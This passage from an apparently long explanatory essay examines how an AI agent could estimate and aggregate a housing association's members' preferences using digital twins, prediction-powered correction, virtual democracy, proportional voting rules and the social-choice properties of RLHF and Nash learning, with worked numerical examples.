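Giving the model more of a person's answers helped in this study, but going from three-quarters of the answers to all of them raised the correlation by less than 0.01 on average. Picking the questions on which people differ most worked no better than picking questions at random. The researchers suggest that choosing questions by their relevance to the one being asked might work better, but they did not test this.

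Everyday writing seems to be poor material for simulating a person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three other models people's social-media posts and had the models answer a 60-question personality questionnaire as the posts' writer would. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. For people with very high or low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle. These are the people whose views an agent would be least likely to guess, and giving it their emails may not help much.

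All four models in that test are a few years old. Zhang and Ma tested more recent ones, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on Twin-2K-500 and got similar results. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, and most correlations on single questions were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the correlation was no better than chance. Stronger models have come out since, but the ones they tested improved little on GPT-4.1.

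### Estimating the group's view

An agent that only needs the group's overall view can tolerate errors about individuals if they cancel out, but the twins' errors only partly do. In the mega-study, the average of the twins' answers differed from the average of people's answers by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as precise as asking ten people at random. Adding more twins would not improve the estimate, because they share a model and its leanings. For the association, twins of all 1,000 members would estimate average opinion about as precisely as the dozen votes an ordinary ballot might draw, if those voters were randomly selected.

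Language models can still help when human answers are very thin. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants saw pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes and chose the one they preferred. There were 267 participants, 67 policies and 8,719 choices. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

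1. They drew a random sample of participants.
2. They fine-tuned a language model on the sample's choices, along with each person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning.
3. The model predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants from the same background facts.
4. The researchers pooled real and predicted choices, worked out how often each policy won its comparisons, and checked the result against all 267 participants' real choices.

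A sample of 5%, or 13 people, reproduced about 30% of the variation between policies in how often they won, and adding the predictions raised this to about 75%. The 13 people made about 430 choices in total, so each policy came up only about 13 times, and chance had a large effect on how often it won. The predictions reduced this effect. With a quarter of the participants in the sample, the gain fell to 7 to 10 percentage points, and the paper describes the method as effective only for samples below about 30%.

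The models predicted individuals' choices moderately well. The best one, trained on half the participants, predicted 77% of the other half's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. All the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some changed many of their predictions when the order of the two policies was reversed. The models, which include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, and the study tried to estimate the opinion of 267 volunteers, not of Brazil as a whole. Anyone using such systems in politics also has to guard against planted text that steers them, which Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

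Estimating a group's preferences doesn't require simulating any of its actual members. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) had a language model answer surveys as up to 300 invented people with varied values and habits. They then used most of each survey's questions to weight these personas so that the weighted total of their answers matched the published results, and used the remaining questions as a test. Many personas got a weight of zero.

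Across 14 American surveys, the average squared error in the share of people choosing an answer was 0.014, a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Two simpler ways of inventing personas, with weights fitted in the same way, had average squared errors of 0.026 and 0.029. On one survey, replacing the fitted weights with equal ones raised the typical error from about 10 points to 16.

The association's agent could fit such weights from past ballot totals, without data about individual members. But it would need results on dozens of questions, and the personas would not show which members object. The method also depends on which opinions the model can imitate. The error was 0.024 for Hong Kong, compared with about 0.015 for the United States and Britain. It was largest on the questions where opinion in Hong Kong differs most from American opinion, and there the estimates were skewed towards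 the American answers.

### Judging a stand-in by the group's decision

Jarrett and colleagues judge a stand-in by whether the group still reaches an equivalent outcome. They tested language models as stand-ins using records of 1,662 discussions of political questions in Britain. In each discussion, three to five people each wrote an opinion, a language model acting as mediator drafted a joint statement, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the discussions to write a participant's criticism, then reran the mediator's revision in the others with the models' criticisms in place of people's own.

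Another model estimated how much each replaced participant would have agreed with the new statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all with fine-tuned stand-ins, even when they replaced the whole group, but it fell significantly with models that weren't fine-tuned.

The task was easier than the association's would be, because each stand-in had the person's written opinion on the question under discussion and was elaborating on a stated preference. No participants rated the new statements, although the researchers say that human endorsement is the firmest test. They present the stand-ins as a way to simulate group decisions and advise against using them in place of accountable people.

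Judging stand-ins by outcomes can also let a poor one pass when the procedure would have ignored the person anyway. When a stand-in replaced only one participant, a language model rated the resulting statements about equally close to the original, whichever stand-in had written the criticism. The researchers attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard criticisms unlike the rest. An association that tested twins this way might conclude that they represent a lone dissenter well, even though neither her twin's vote nor her own would have changed the result.

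### Correcting the estimate with a small sample

The agent can measure how far its predictions are off by asking some of the people it has made predictions about. Suppose it predicts that 70% of the 1,000 members approve of a new cleaning contract. It picks 200 at random and asks them. It had predicted 68% approval among these 200, but only 60% approve. The predictions were 8 points too high for the people it can check, so it takes 8 points off the overall figure and arrives at 62%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference:

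corrected estimate = prediction for everyone + (sample's real answers − prediction for the sample)

The same sum can also start with the sample, where 60% are in favour. The model's prediction for the whole membership is 2 points higher than its prediction for the sample, so the estimate is 62%. The agent relies on the model only for those 2 points. If the sample is random, the correction removes the model's average error, however inaccurate the model is.

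The corrected estimate of 62% is better than the sample's own 60% only if the model predicts the differences between members' answers well enough. With answers from 200 randomly chosen members out of 1,000 and no model, the typical error is about 3.1 points. If the model's yes-or-no predictions correlate with members' answers at 0.20, as in the mega-study, the typical error of the corrected estimate is about 3.8 points, so the agent would do better to ignore the model. At 0.59, the best figure from the German data, it is about 2.7 points. In this example, the correction reduces the typical error only when the correlation is above about 0.48.

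A refined version avoids the loss by scaling down the model's contribution when the model predicts poorly. With a correlation of 0.20, the agent would add about a fifth of the 2 points and get 60.4%. The predictions would then improve the estimate about as much as seven extra respondents would, compared with about 77 at a correlation of 0.59.

The correction improves the estimate for the group but not the individual twins. Zhang and Ma corrected twins' answers to a personality questionnaire, using a quarter or half of the human participants to measure the average error on each question. This nearly eliminated the differences between twins and people in average personality scores, but had little effect on the correlations for single questions. Subtracting 8 points from every member's predicted approval doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help the agent identify who opposes the contract.

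All of this assumes that the model's average error is the same for people who answer and people who don't. Suppose half the members are retired and half go out to work, and all 200 replies come from retired members because the agent asked on weekday mornings. The agent had predicted 68% approval among the retired and 72% among the others. The actual figures are 60% and 80%, so true approval is 70%. The original prediction was also 70%, because its two errors cancelled out. The correction subtracts the 8-point error found among the retired, which lowers the estimate to 62%. Asking another 200 retired members would not fix this and would make the agent more confident in the wrong figure.

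Such differences between groups are likely, because twins were more accurate for some kinds of people than for others in both the mega-study and the Brazilian data. If some people from each group reply, the agent can correct each group separately and weight the results by group size. In the example, this gives 60% and 80%, and the correct total of 70%. But separate corrections fail when the people who reply differ from the rest of their group, for instance if the retired members who reply are mainly those unhappy with the current cleaners. The agent would therefore do better to draw 200 names at random and keep asking until nearly all have replied than to collect 400 replies from an open invitation.

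## Letting predicted preferences vote

A random sample can correct an estimate of how many members approve of one contract, but the agent can't draw a new sample for each of the week's 300 choices. It can instead use virtual democracy, which predicts how each member would rank the options and counts those predictions as votes. Such a system succeeds if the winning option is the one that would have won with real ballots.

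### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system for self-driving cars from the Moral Machine data, which came to 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors. It works as follows:

1. Each visitor sees 13 dilemmas in a session and chooses which of two groups the car should spare. The features include the number of characters of each of 20 types (such as girls, male athletes and dogs), whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
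2. The system fits a preference vector to each visitor's choices. It has 23 weights, one for each of the 22 features and one for the total number of characters. The formula resembles Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve, so a utility difference of 1 gives the better option an 84% chance instead of 73%.
3. The system averages the 1.3 million vectors into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it computes each outcome's utility from the averaged vector and takes the highest.

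The averaging saves time, since a car about to crash can't count 1.3 million predicted rankings in time to act. The full count was too slow even for the researchers' own tests, so they drew voters at random instead.

### Why most voting rules then agree

Voting rules often produce different winners from the same ballots, so a system that counts ballots normally has to choose one rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that their averaged model makes this choice unnecessary. The model describes society as one person whose tastes fluctuate. Each option's utility varies randomly around a typical value, and the size of the variation is the same for every option. The probability of each ranking represents the share of voters who hold it.

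If contractor P has a higher typical utility than contractor Q, then in this model any ranking with P above Q is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A voting rule could elect Q and not P only if it favoured Q for its name or penalised P for rising in someone's ranking. The Borda count, a count of first places and most other common rules do neither. Under all of them, the option with the highest typical utility is therefore a winner, and the car can find that option without counting any ballots.

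The rules agree because the model averages the voters, and they would agree whatever the voters were like. The averaged model describes one person with fluctuating tastes, so it can't represent two opposed camps. When voters do form such camps and the system models each one separately, the rules can disagree.

### How accurate the models are

Nobody knows which outcome 1.3 million people would elect in a new dilemma, so the researchers could not test the whole system against the public's real choice and tested its parts separately. To test the models of individual voters, they invented voters with known weights and used those weights to generate comparisons. They then fitted a weight vector to each voter's comparisons and checked how often a Borda count picked the same winner from five options with the fitted vectors as with the true ones.

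| Invented voters | Features | Same winner with 30 comparisons each | Same winner with 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More voters help because the models' random mistakes partly cancel out. More features make each voter's weights harder to estimate. Moral Machine visitors gave about 14 answers each for 23 weights, which is less data per weight than in any of these tests. The researchers concede that this may be too little for truly accurate models. They point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other visitors' answers also help to estimate each visitor's weights.

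The researchers tested the averaging step on the real data by comparing the averaged vector's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the models' collective choice, but the match could be just as high if the individual models described their voters poorly.

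### Keeping each voter's model

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, describes a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that must decide which organisation receives each incoming food donation. The voters are donors, recipient organisations, employees and the volunteers who deliver the food. Each answered about 100 comparisons between two possible recipients, and the models built from these answers predict roughly 90% of comparisons correctly.

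Each comparison stated the type of donation and seven features of each recipient. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which reuses the models of 18 of these stakeholders, lists the features:

- travel time from the donor
- the size of the organisation
- access to food in its neighbourhood
- median income there
- the poverty rate there
- weeks since its last donation
- donations received in the past three months

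When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks hundreds of organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The stakeholders decided how much weight each of the four groups carries. The system explains its recommendations by showing an organisation's average position in each group's predicted rankings and the features on which it stands out, such as ranking eighth for driving distance. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the Borda count in the same way for AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not implement it.

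In the housing association, a member would spend 50 minutes once on 100 comparisons, at half a minute each, instead of two and a half hours voting every week. Members may take less care over the comparisons than the charity's stakeholders did, who were a few dozen people who deal with food donations regularly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe those stakeholders as well informed and exceptionally thoughtful in their answers. Careful answers make for better models, but they don't show that the stakeholders were satisfied with the allocations the system later recommended.

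### Which voting rule withstands prediction errors

An agent that keeps the individual models has to choose a voting rule. Kahng and colleagues argue that it should pick one that is likely to give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones. To compare rules, they assume that prediction errors follow the Mallows model, which generates each predicted ranking from the voter's true ranking. For every pair of options, the model keeps the true order with a fixed probability and otherwise reverses it. If the results contradict each other (A above B, B above C, C above A), the procedure starts again. Under this model, options next to each other in a person's ranking change places more often than options far apart.

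For these errors, Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is very unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose average scores are well apart, and that the risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that rules that always follow pairwise majorities lack this protection and can reverse two options even when the true majority is large. These rules place one option above another whenever more than half the voters do, unless the majorities form a cycle.

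Suppose 540 of the association's 1,000 members rank three painters in the order Ash, Birch, Cole, and the other 460 rank them Birch, Cole, Ash. The models correctly order painters who are next to each other in a member's ranking 80% of the time. Under the random-swap procedure, they then correctly order a member's first and last choices about 91% of the time, and 84% of all comparisons are correct.

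Of the 1,000 members, 540 actually prefer Ash to both Birch and Cole, so a rule that follows pairwise majorities would elect Ash. But Ash's supporters all rank Birch second, and the models reverse the two for a fifth of them, or 108 people. The other 460 members rank Birch first and Ash last, and the models reverse the two for only about 39 of them. That leaves about 471 predicted votes for Ash and 529 for Birch, so the same rule elects Birch. With 1,000 members, the predictions elect Birch more than 99% of the time, and a larger membership would make that result even more likely.

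The Borda count gives less weight to the comparisons that are most often wrong. A member who ranks Ash just ahead of Birch gives Ash one more point than Birch, while a member who ranks Birch first and Ash last gives Birch two more points than Ash. Birch leads Ash by 380 points on the true rankings and by about 270 on the predicted ones, so the winner stays the same.

This doesn't make Birch the right choice. The Borda count elects Birch even when the predictions are perfect, although most members prefer Ash. If the association's rules call for majority decisions, the agent can't switch to the Borda count just because it tolerates errors better.

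The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't establish how far apart the scores must be. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, when the voters' true rankings were all variations on one common order, the Borda count never reversed two options as long as the models got neighbouring options right at least 77% of the time. With less accurate models it sometimes reversed options, but the risk fell quickly as the gap between two options' scores grew. The simulated errors came from the same random swaps that the theorem assumes, so the simulations can't show whether real prediction errors behave this way.

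If the agent keeps the individual models, the choice of shortlist can also affect which option wins. Suppose half the members rank five options A, B, C, D, E and half rank them D, E, A, B, C. Option A wins the Borda count with an average of 3 points to D's 2.5. If the shortlist omits B and C, D wins with 1.5 points to A's 1, although no member's preferences have changed. An agent that draws up its own shortlists could therefore change the winner by including or omitting options that would have lost. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when the Borda count runs on their averaged model.

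### When the models share a mistake

The proof for the Borda count multiplies the voters' error probabilities together, which is valid only if the errors are independent. It also assumes that each prediction varies around the person's true ranking without systematic bias. Models that share a list of features or a language model may well violate both assumptions.

Suppose members prefer Birch to Cole because Birch offers a long guarantee, but the agent's list of features leaves guarantees out, so 486 of the 1,000 models wrongly place Cole above Birch. If the models get every other comparison right, they are still 84% accurate (486 errors in 3,000 comparisons), the same as with random swaps. But every error now moves points from Birch to Cole.

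| Borda points | Ash | Birch | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rankings | 1,080 | 1,460 | 460 |
| Random swaps | about 1,057 | about 1,329 | about 614 |
| Shared mistake | 1,080 | 974 | 946 |

Ash now wins, and would still win with a million members, because the same share of their models would make the same mistake. An agent that knows only that its models are 84% accurate therefore can't tell whether their joint decision is reliable.

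Asking a few members would reveal the problem. All 1,000 members prefer Birch to Cole, but the models predict that 514 prefer Birch and 486 prefer Cole. If the agent asked ten members at random, all ten would choose Birch. If the models were right, the chance of getting ten answers for Birch would be about 1 in 800.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed visitors to cancel out. This is plausible for hasty clicks, but combining answers wouldn't correct a misconception that most visitors share or supply missing information. The Moral Machine's dilemmas, for example, leave out how likely and how serious the injuries are. The digital twins' errors were also skewed, for example towards accepting hiring by algorithm.

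### Giving minorities a share of the decisions

Even if every prediction is right, the same members may lose every vote. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if 51% of voters always agree, choosing the most popular option each time gives them 100% of the decisions. They study rules that spread influence over a series of decisions, with each voter approving one or more options each time. Under these rules, a group with 30% of the voters that always agrees should get its way at least 30% of the time. If 300 of the association's members formed such a group, they should get their way on at least 90 of the week's 300 choices. A stronger version also covers groups that agree only some of the time. If those members agreed on half the choices, they should get their way on at least 45.

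One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that a Swedish mathematician proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Each decision creates a fixed load, which the rule divides among the people who approve of the winning option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load among its supporters as low as possible, so people who have already won many decisions find it harder to win again.

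Suppose 700 members always want one thing and 300 always want another, and each decision creates a load of 2,100 points, split equally among the winning side's members. A win adds 3 points to each majority member's load or 7 points to each minority member's. The majority wins the first two decisions, which brings its members to 6 points each. A third win would take them to 9, while a first win would take minority members only to 7, so the minority wins the third decision. The next three decisions follow the same pattern, and the majority wins the seventh and eighth. The ninth is a tie because a win would take either side's members to 21 points, and whichever side loses it wins the tenth. After ten decisions, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

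Chandak and colleagues examine two other rules. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same budget and charges the supporters of each winning option. Proportional Approval Voting scores a sequence of decisions by giving it one point for the first decision a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. It picks the sequence with the highest total across all voters.

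| Rule | What the agent must know in advance | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | In the group's share of decisions, at least one member approves the result, but not always the same member |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of decisions | At least one member personally approves the group's full share, if the group always agrees |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All options and everyone's preferences | The same, and a smaller share for groups that agree only some of the time |

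The weaker guarantee can make a difference. In one of the researchers' examples, six of ten voters always have an option they all approve, but under Sequential Phragmén each of them approves of only five of the ten outcomes. The Method of Equal Shares would guarantee that at least one of them approves of six. For choices an agent knows about in advance, such as next month's repairs, it could go further by predicting everyone's preferences on all of them at once and using Proportional Approval Voting.

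Chandak and colleagues applied the rules to ballots from general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more equally among voters than choosing the most popular option on each issue did, and average satisfaction was almost the same.

They also returned to the Moral Machine data, training a separate model for each of 197 countries and one combined model on 100 answers from each country. They let the country models vote in 100 rounds on dilemmas chosen to divide them. The combined model picked the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84% of rounds. No real people judged the outcomes, so satisfaction here means agreement with each country model's prediction. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally and did better for the less satisfied countries. So training one model on equal amounts of data from each country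 did not give the countries a proportional say.

The main weakness of these rules for the association is that they count every decision equally. The 300 members could get their way on 90 choices of light bulbs and doormats and still lose on the boiler. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance as a possible extension. The rules also protect only the preferences that the models predict. If the agent's prototypes give no weight to step-free access, a wheelchair user's share of decisions will match preferences that leave it out. Members also have some reason to give false answers, since no proportional rule can prevent people from gaining by misreporting what they approve.

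### Delegates for absent voters

Some members may want to vote for themselves when they have time. Under a proportional rule, if the agent records an absent member as approving nothing, her load doesn't grow while she is away. When she returns, it is lower than everyone else's, so she has more influence than people who voted every time.

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) tested artificial delegates as a remedy in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*. Each delegate is a model that votes for one person, only when that person is absent. It learns a preference vector and a threshold from the person's past votes, then approves every option whose predicted utility reaches the threshold.

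The researchers ran 100 simulations of 20 voters, a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, choosing among five options in each of 50 rounds. They measured how unequal the voters' influence was and how long each voter went without approving a decision. Absences made both worse under two of the three proportional rules. Under the third, Phragmén's rule, voters went longer without approving a decision, but influence became more equal. When delegates replaced the absent voters, the results typically did not differ significantly from those with full turnout.

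Fairness changed little until voters missed more than half the rounds. When they missed nearly all of them, the delegates had too few past votes to learn from. The association's members might miss far more than half, but with 300 choices a week they could still supply enough examples. A simulated voter who missed half of 50 rounds cast 25 votes. If members answered 1.2% of the agent's questions, the response rate on the film site, they would average 3.6 votes a week and reach 25 in about seven weeks. Some members would vote much less often than others, though, and the agent would have nothing to train a delegate on for those who never vote.

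Shah and colleagues simulated their voters, under conditions that favoured the delegates. The voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates fit, with a little random noise, and their preferences never changed. Voters in the majority and the minority were equally likely to be absent. If the people who miss votes are mostly night workers, their delegates will have the fewest examples to learn from, and most of the errors will affect that group. The agent could reduce this problem by directing more of its questions to members who rarely vote, at times when they are likely to answer.

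## Reducing a population to one score, and keeping its disagreements

A separate model for each member needs a fair number of answers from that member. If the agent has only one or two answers from most members, it can merge all the answers into a single preference vector, or a single score for each option, and then choose as though it worked for one person. Companies that train chatbots on people's choices usually do this. How the agent merges the answers affects who gets their way, and the usual methods can give little influence to minorities and to people who care a great deal.

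### Averaging preference vectors

The Moral Machine system averaged its visitors' vectors. Feffer and colleagues worked out how this kind of averaging affects a minority. They assume that the population has two groups, that everyone in a group has the same vector, that all vectors have the same length, and that options are spread evenly in all directions. They consider only choices on which the two groups disagree.

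Suppose 700 members care only about price and 300 care only about quiet, so the two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart. The average has a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on quiet, which puts it 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. By the agreement formula, the groups disagree in 90/180 of all choices, and the average gives a different result from the majority's vector in 23.2/180 of all choices. The minority wins all of the disputes in this second set. With 30% of the members, it therefore wins 23.2/90, or 26%, of the disputes.

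Its share falls as the groups move further apart. At 150 degrees they disagree about most things, and the minority's weights mostly shorten the average instead of turning it. The average then lies only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 12.5% of disputes. For a week of 300 choices, the numbers are:

| Angle between the groups | Disputed choices | Won by the minority | 30% of the disputes |
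|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 60° | 100 | 28 | 30 |
| 90° | 150 | 39 | 45 |
| 120° | 200 | 42 | 60 |
| 150° | 250 | 31 | 75 |
| 180° | 300 | 0 | 90 |

Averaging is nearly proportional when the groups mostly agree and the minority has little to lose. Smaller minorities do even worse. A group with 10% of the members, whose preferences point 150 degrees away from the majority's, wins about 2% of its disputes with the majority.

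These figures assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can report one that makes the average match its true preferences. In the price and quiet example, the 700 members would have to pretend to like noise by reporting a weight of 0.90 on price and −0.43 on quiet. Their false weight on quiet cancels the minority's real one (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0), so the average depends on price alone and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve its position by changing its report. If the groups are almost exactly opposed (more than about 155 degrees apart, for a 30% minority), no stable outcome exists, because one group or the other can always gain by changing its report.

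The researchers argue informally that members wouldn't need to coordinate, as long as they know the group sizes and the direction of the average. But their model lets people report vectors directly. Members who only compare pairs of options would have a harder task, because they would have to work out how someone with the false vector would answer each question.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to lie, but also the minority's influence, since the median of 700 identical weights and 300 others is always the majority's weight. Another method uses the weights of one member picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average. If the agent drew a new member for each choice, the minority would usually win between 34 and 56 of 150 disputes. For one large decision, such as the boiler, the outcome would depend on a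 single draw, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier economists who objected that this leaves too much to chance.

### One score fitted to everyone's choices

Averaging vectors still requires a vector for each person. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's choices, skips that step:

1. Many people compare pairs of answers that a language model has written.
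2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer one score, to all the comparisons together. They use the Bradley-Terry formula as if one person had made every choice.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted scores as the utilities of a "mythical" user. The website Chatbot Arena used the same kind of fit to rank language models from visitors' votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) recounts the result that these scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count when all pairs of options are compared equally often. The association's agent could fit such scores to members' ballots without recording who gave which answer.

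Suppose 100 members have to choose between a bicycle store (A) and a ramp at the front door (B). Sixty of them value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other forty, who use prams or wheelchairs, value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. The average utility is 0.40 for A and 0.66 for B, so B is better by this measure.

Each member makes one comparison. The result depends on the constant in the Bradley-Terry formula, which Gölz and colleagues call the temperature. A higher temperature here means fewer errors. At a temperature of 5, each of the sixty has a 38% chance of picking B and each of the forty has a 98% chance, so B gets about 62% of the choices. At a temperature of 50, the sixty almost always pick A, and A gets about 60% of the choices.

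The last column below gives the difference in utility that a single imaginary member would need to produce the same split. The true average difference is 0.26.

| Temperature | The sixty pick B | The forty pick B | B's share | Fitted advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 69% | 56% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 38% | 98% | 62% | 0.10 |
| 16 | 17% | almost 100% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1% | almost 100% | 40% | −0.01 |

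Members who make more errors lead the agent to a better choice because their errors depend on how much they care. Someone who is almost indifferent picks almost at random, so over many such people the votes for A and B nearly cancel. Someone who cares a lot picks the same option nearly every time. Counting noisy choices therefore gives strong preferences more weight, while counting error-free choices gives everyone one full vote. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking B rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, and the fitted advantage is nearly correct. At 5, the forty already pick B almost every time, so B's share would hardly change if they cared twice as much.

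If all members had the same utilities, the fitted advantage would be correct at every temperature. The distortion comes from differences in their utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result in which the effect of pooling depends on how widely preferences vary.

The noisier the answers, the more of them the agent needs to work out members' preferences. With these 100 members, B would come out ahead about nine times in ten at a temperature of 1, and more than 99% of the time at 5. The noise also has to depend on how much members care, and the agent learns nothing about that from a member who taps the first button without reading. An agent that wants to know how much members care would do better to ask for a rough rating than to rely on mistakes that happen to reveal it.

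### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculated how bad these losses can get. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same temperature β, and that the number of people answering grows without limit. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

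(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The ratio of the Bradley-Terry curve's slope at zero to its average slope up to the largest possible difference in utility is 1.08 at a temperature of 1, 2.53 at 5 and 25 at 50. At a temperature of 5, a difference of 1 raises the chance of picking the preferred option to 49 percentage points above one half. A difference of 0.1 raises it by 12 points, rather than the 5 that a proportional effect would give. At that temperature, weak preferences can therefore count about two and a half times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

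The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no information. For example, at a temperature of 5, 199 of 1,000 members could value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 801 value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When the special option is compared with any other, the 199 pick it 99% of the time and the 801 pick it 38% of the time, so it is chosen half the time overall. Comparisons between two ordinary options also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. The agent therefore can't identify the special option from any amount of comparison data, and if it chooses blindly among many options, it will almost certainly miss it. The special option's average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 the agent gets from any other option.

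When nothing restricts the choice of option, RLHF picks the Borda winner, whose worst-case distortion is above this minimum. That distortion is at most the square of the minimum, which is 6.4 at a temperature of 5, and at high temperatures it is at least about twice the minimum.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. It treats the choice as a game rather than scoring each option. Two players each name an option, and the option more people prefer wins. The method looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If one option beats every other by a majority, the strategy is to always name that option. If the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the strategy is a lottery over the three. The guarantee holds because the opponent could name the option with the highest average utility. That option can't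 beat the chosen strategy on average, so it can't be better by more than the formula allows.

Nash learning also picks the bicycle store over the ramp, though, because most comparisons favour the store at a temperature of 50. It has a better guarantee than RLHF over all possible populations, but no more information about how much people care.

### Staying near a reference model

Developers don't let training change a chatbot without limit. They start from a reference model and penalise the new one for departing from it, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each answer. A good method should then find the best policy within that limit. (A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers.)

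Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best policy within the limit. RLHF loses its guarantee, and its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with the temperature. The distortion may be unbounded if the developers don't draw the two options in each comparison independently.

The trouble comes from scores that fit well on comparisons with plentiful data and badly on the choice the agent has to make. Suppose the association has three gardeners to choose from, and the temperature is 5. Of its members, 970 value Carr at 1, Adams at 0.2 and Bell at 0, while the remaining 30 value Bell at 1 and the others at 0. Members compared Adams and Bell with Carr 200 times as often as with each other. Both nearly always lost to Carr, but Bell won 3.6% of the time because of his 30 supporters, and Adams won 3.2%. The fitted scores therefore rank Bell above Adams.

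This does no harm while Carr is available. If he retires, the agent hires Bell, who gives an average utility of 0.03, when Adams would have given 0.194, or six and a half times as much. At a temperature of 10, in a similar population with a far smaller group of supporters, the same mistake could reduce average utility by a factor of more than 600. For a language model, Carr corresponds to an answer that the reference model almost never gives and that the limit keeps rare. Nash learning would choose Adams, because he wins 71% of direct comparisons with Bell. An agent that uses fitted scores can guard against this mistake by checking that its data include direct comparisons between the options it has.

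### What the bounds leave out

A worst-case bound describes the least favorable population possible. It doesn't show how common such populations are, or which method does better on an ordinary one. In the ramp example at a temperature of 50, choosing the bicycle store loses a factor of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65, while the bound allows a factor of 25. At a temperature of 5, both methods choose the ramp and lose nothing.

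Distortion has rarely been measured on real ratings. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring utility with the remaining ratings. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group, a noticeable but moderate loss. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing a boiler contract. The researchers have also published a test on ratings generated by a language model, which is weaker evidence about people. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites a reply to the original distortion paper whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", so how well RLHF performs in typical cases is disputed.

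Brodkey and colleagues' own method reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08 by giving different people different options. Before training, the developer names some groups, which may overlap, such as pensioners, parents and night workers. For each group, the method keeps a lottery over the options. When someone answers, it combines the lotteries of all that person's groups, then updates them from the answer. In the long run, every named group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole, and if nearly all of a group's members have the same favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1.

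With four options and ten groups, the proof guarantees nothing until a group has supplied nearly 3,000 comparisons, each from a different person, and the association has only 1,000 members. The method also can't give pensioners and parents different boilers, because all the members share one. It could help with choices that the agent can make separately for each household, such as when to send reminders.

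### Counting decisive people in full

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the average preference vector from pooled comparisons. They first show that if the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the standard fit instead recovers a weighted average, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People who waver between options therefore count more than people with firm preferences.

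Suppose half the members care only about price, with a weight of 1, and half care only about quiet, with a weight of 10. The average vector values quiet ten times as much as price. The standard fit values it only 1.9 times as much. The resulting vector is 22 degrees off, enough to reverse about 12% of choices. Making the second group care even more would barely help, because their pull on the result levels off. (The paper describes such people as ignored in the limit, but by its own formula their pull stops growing and does not vanish.)

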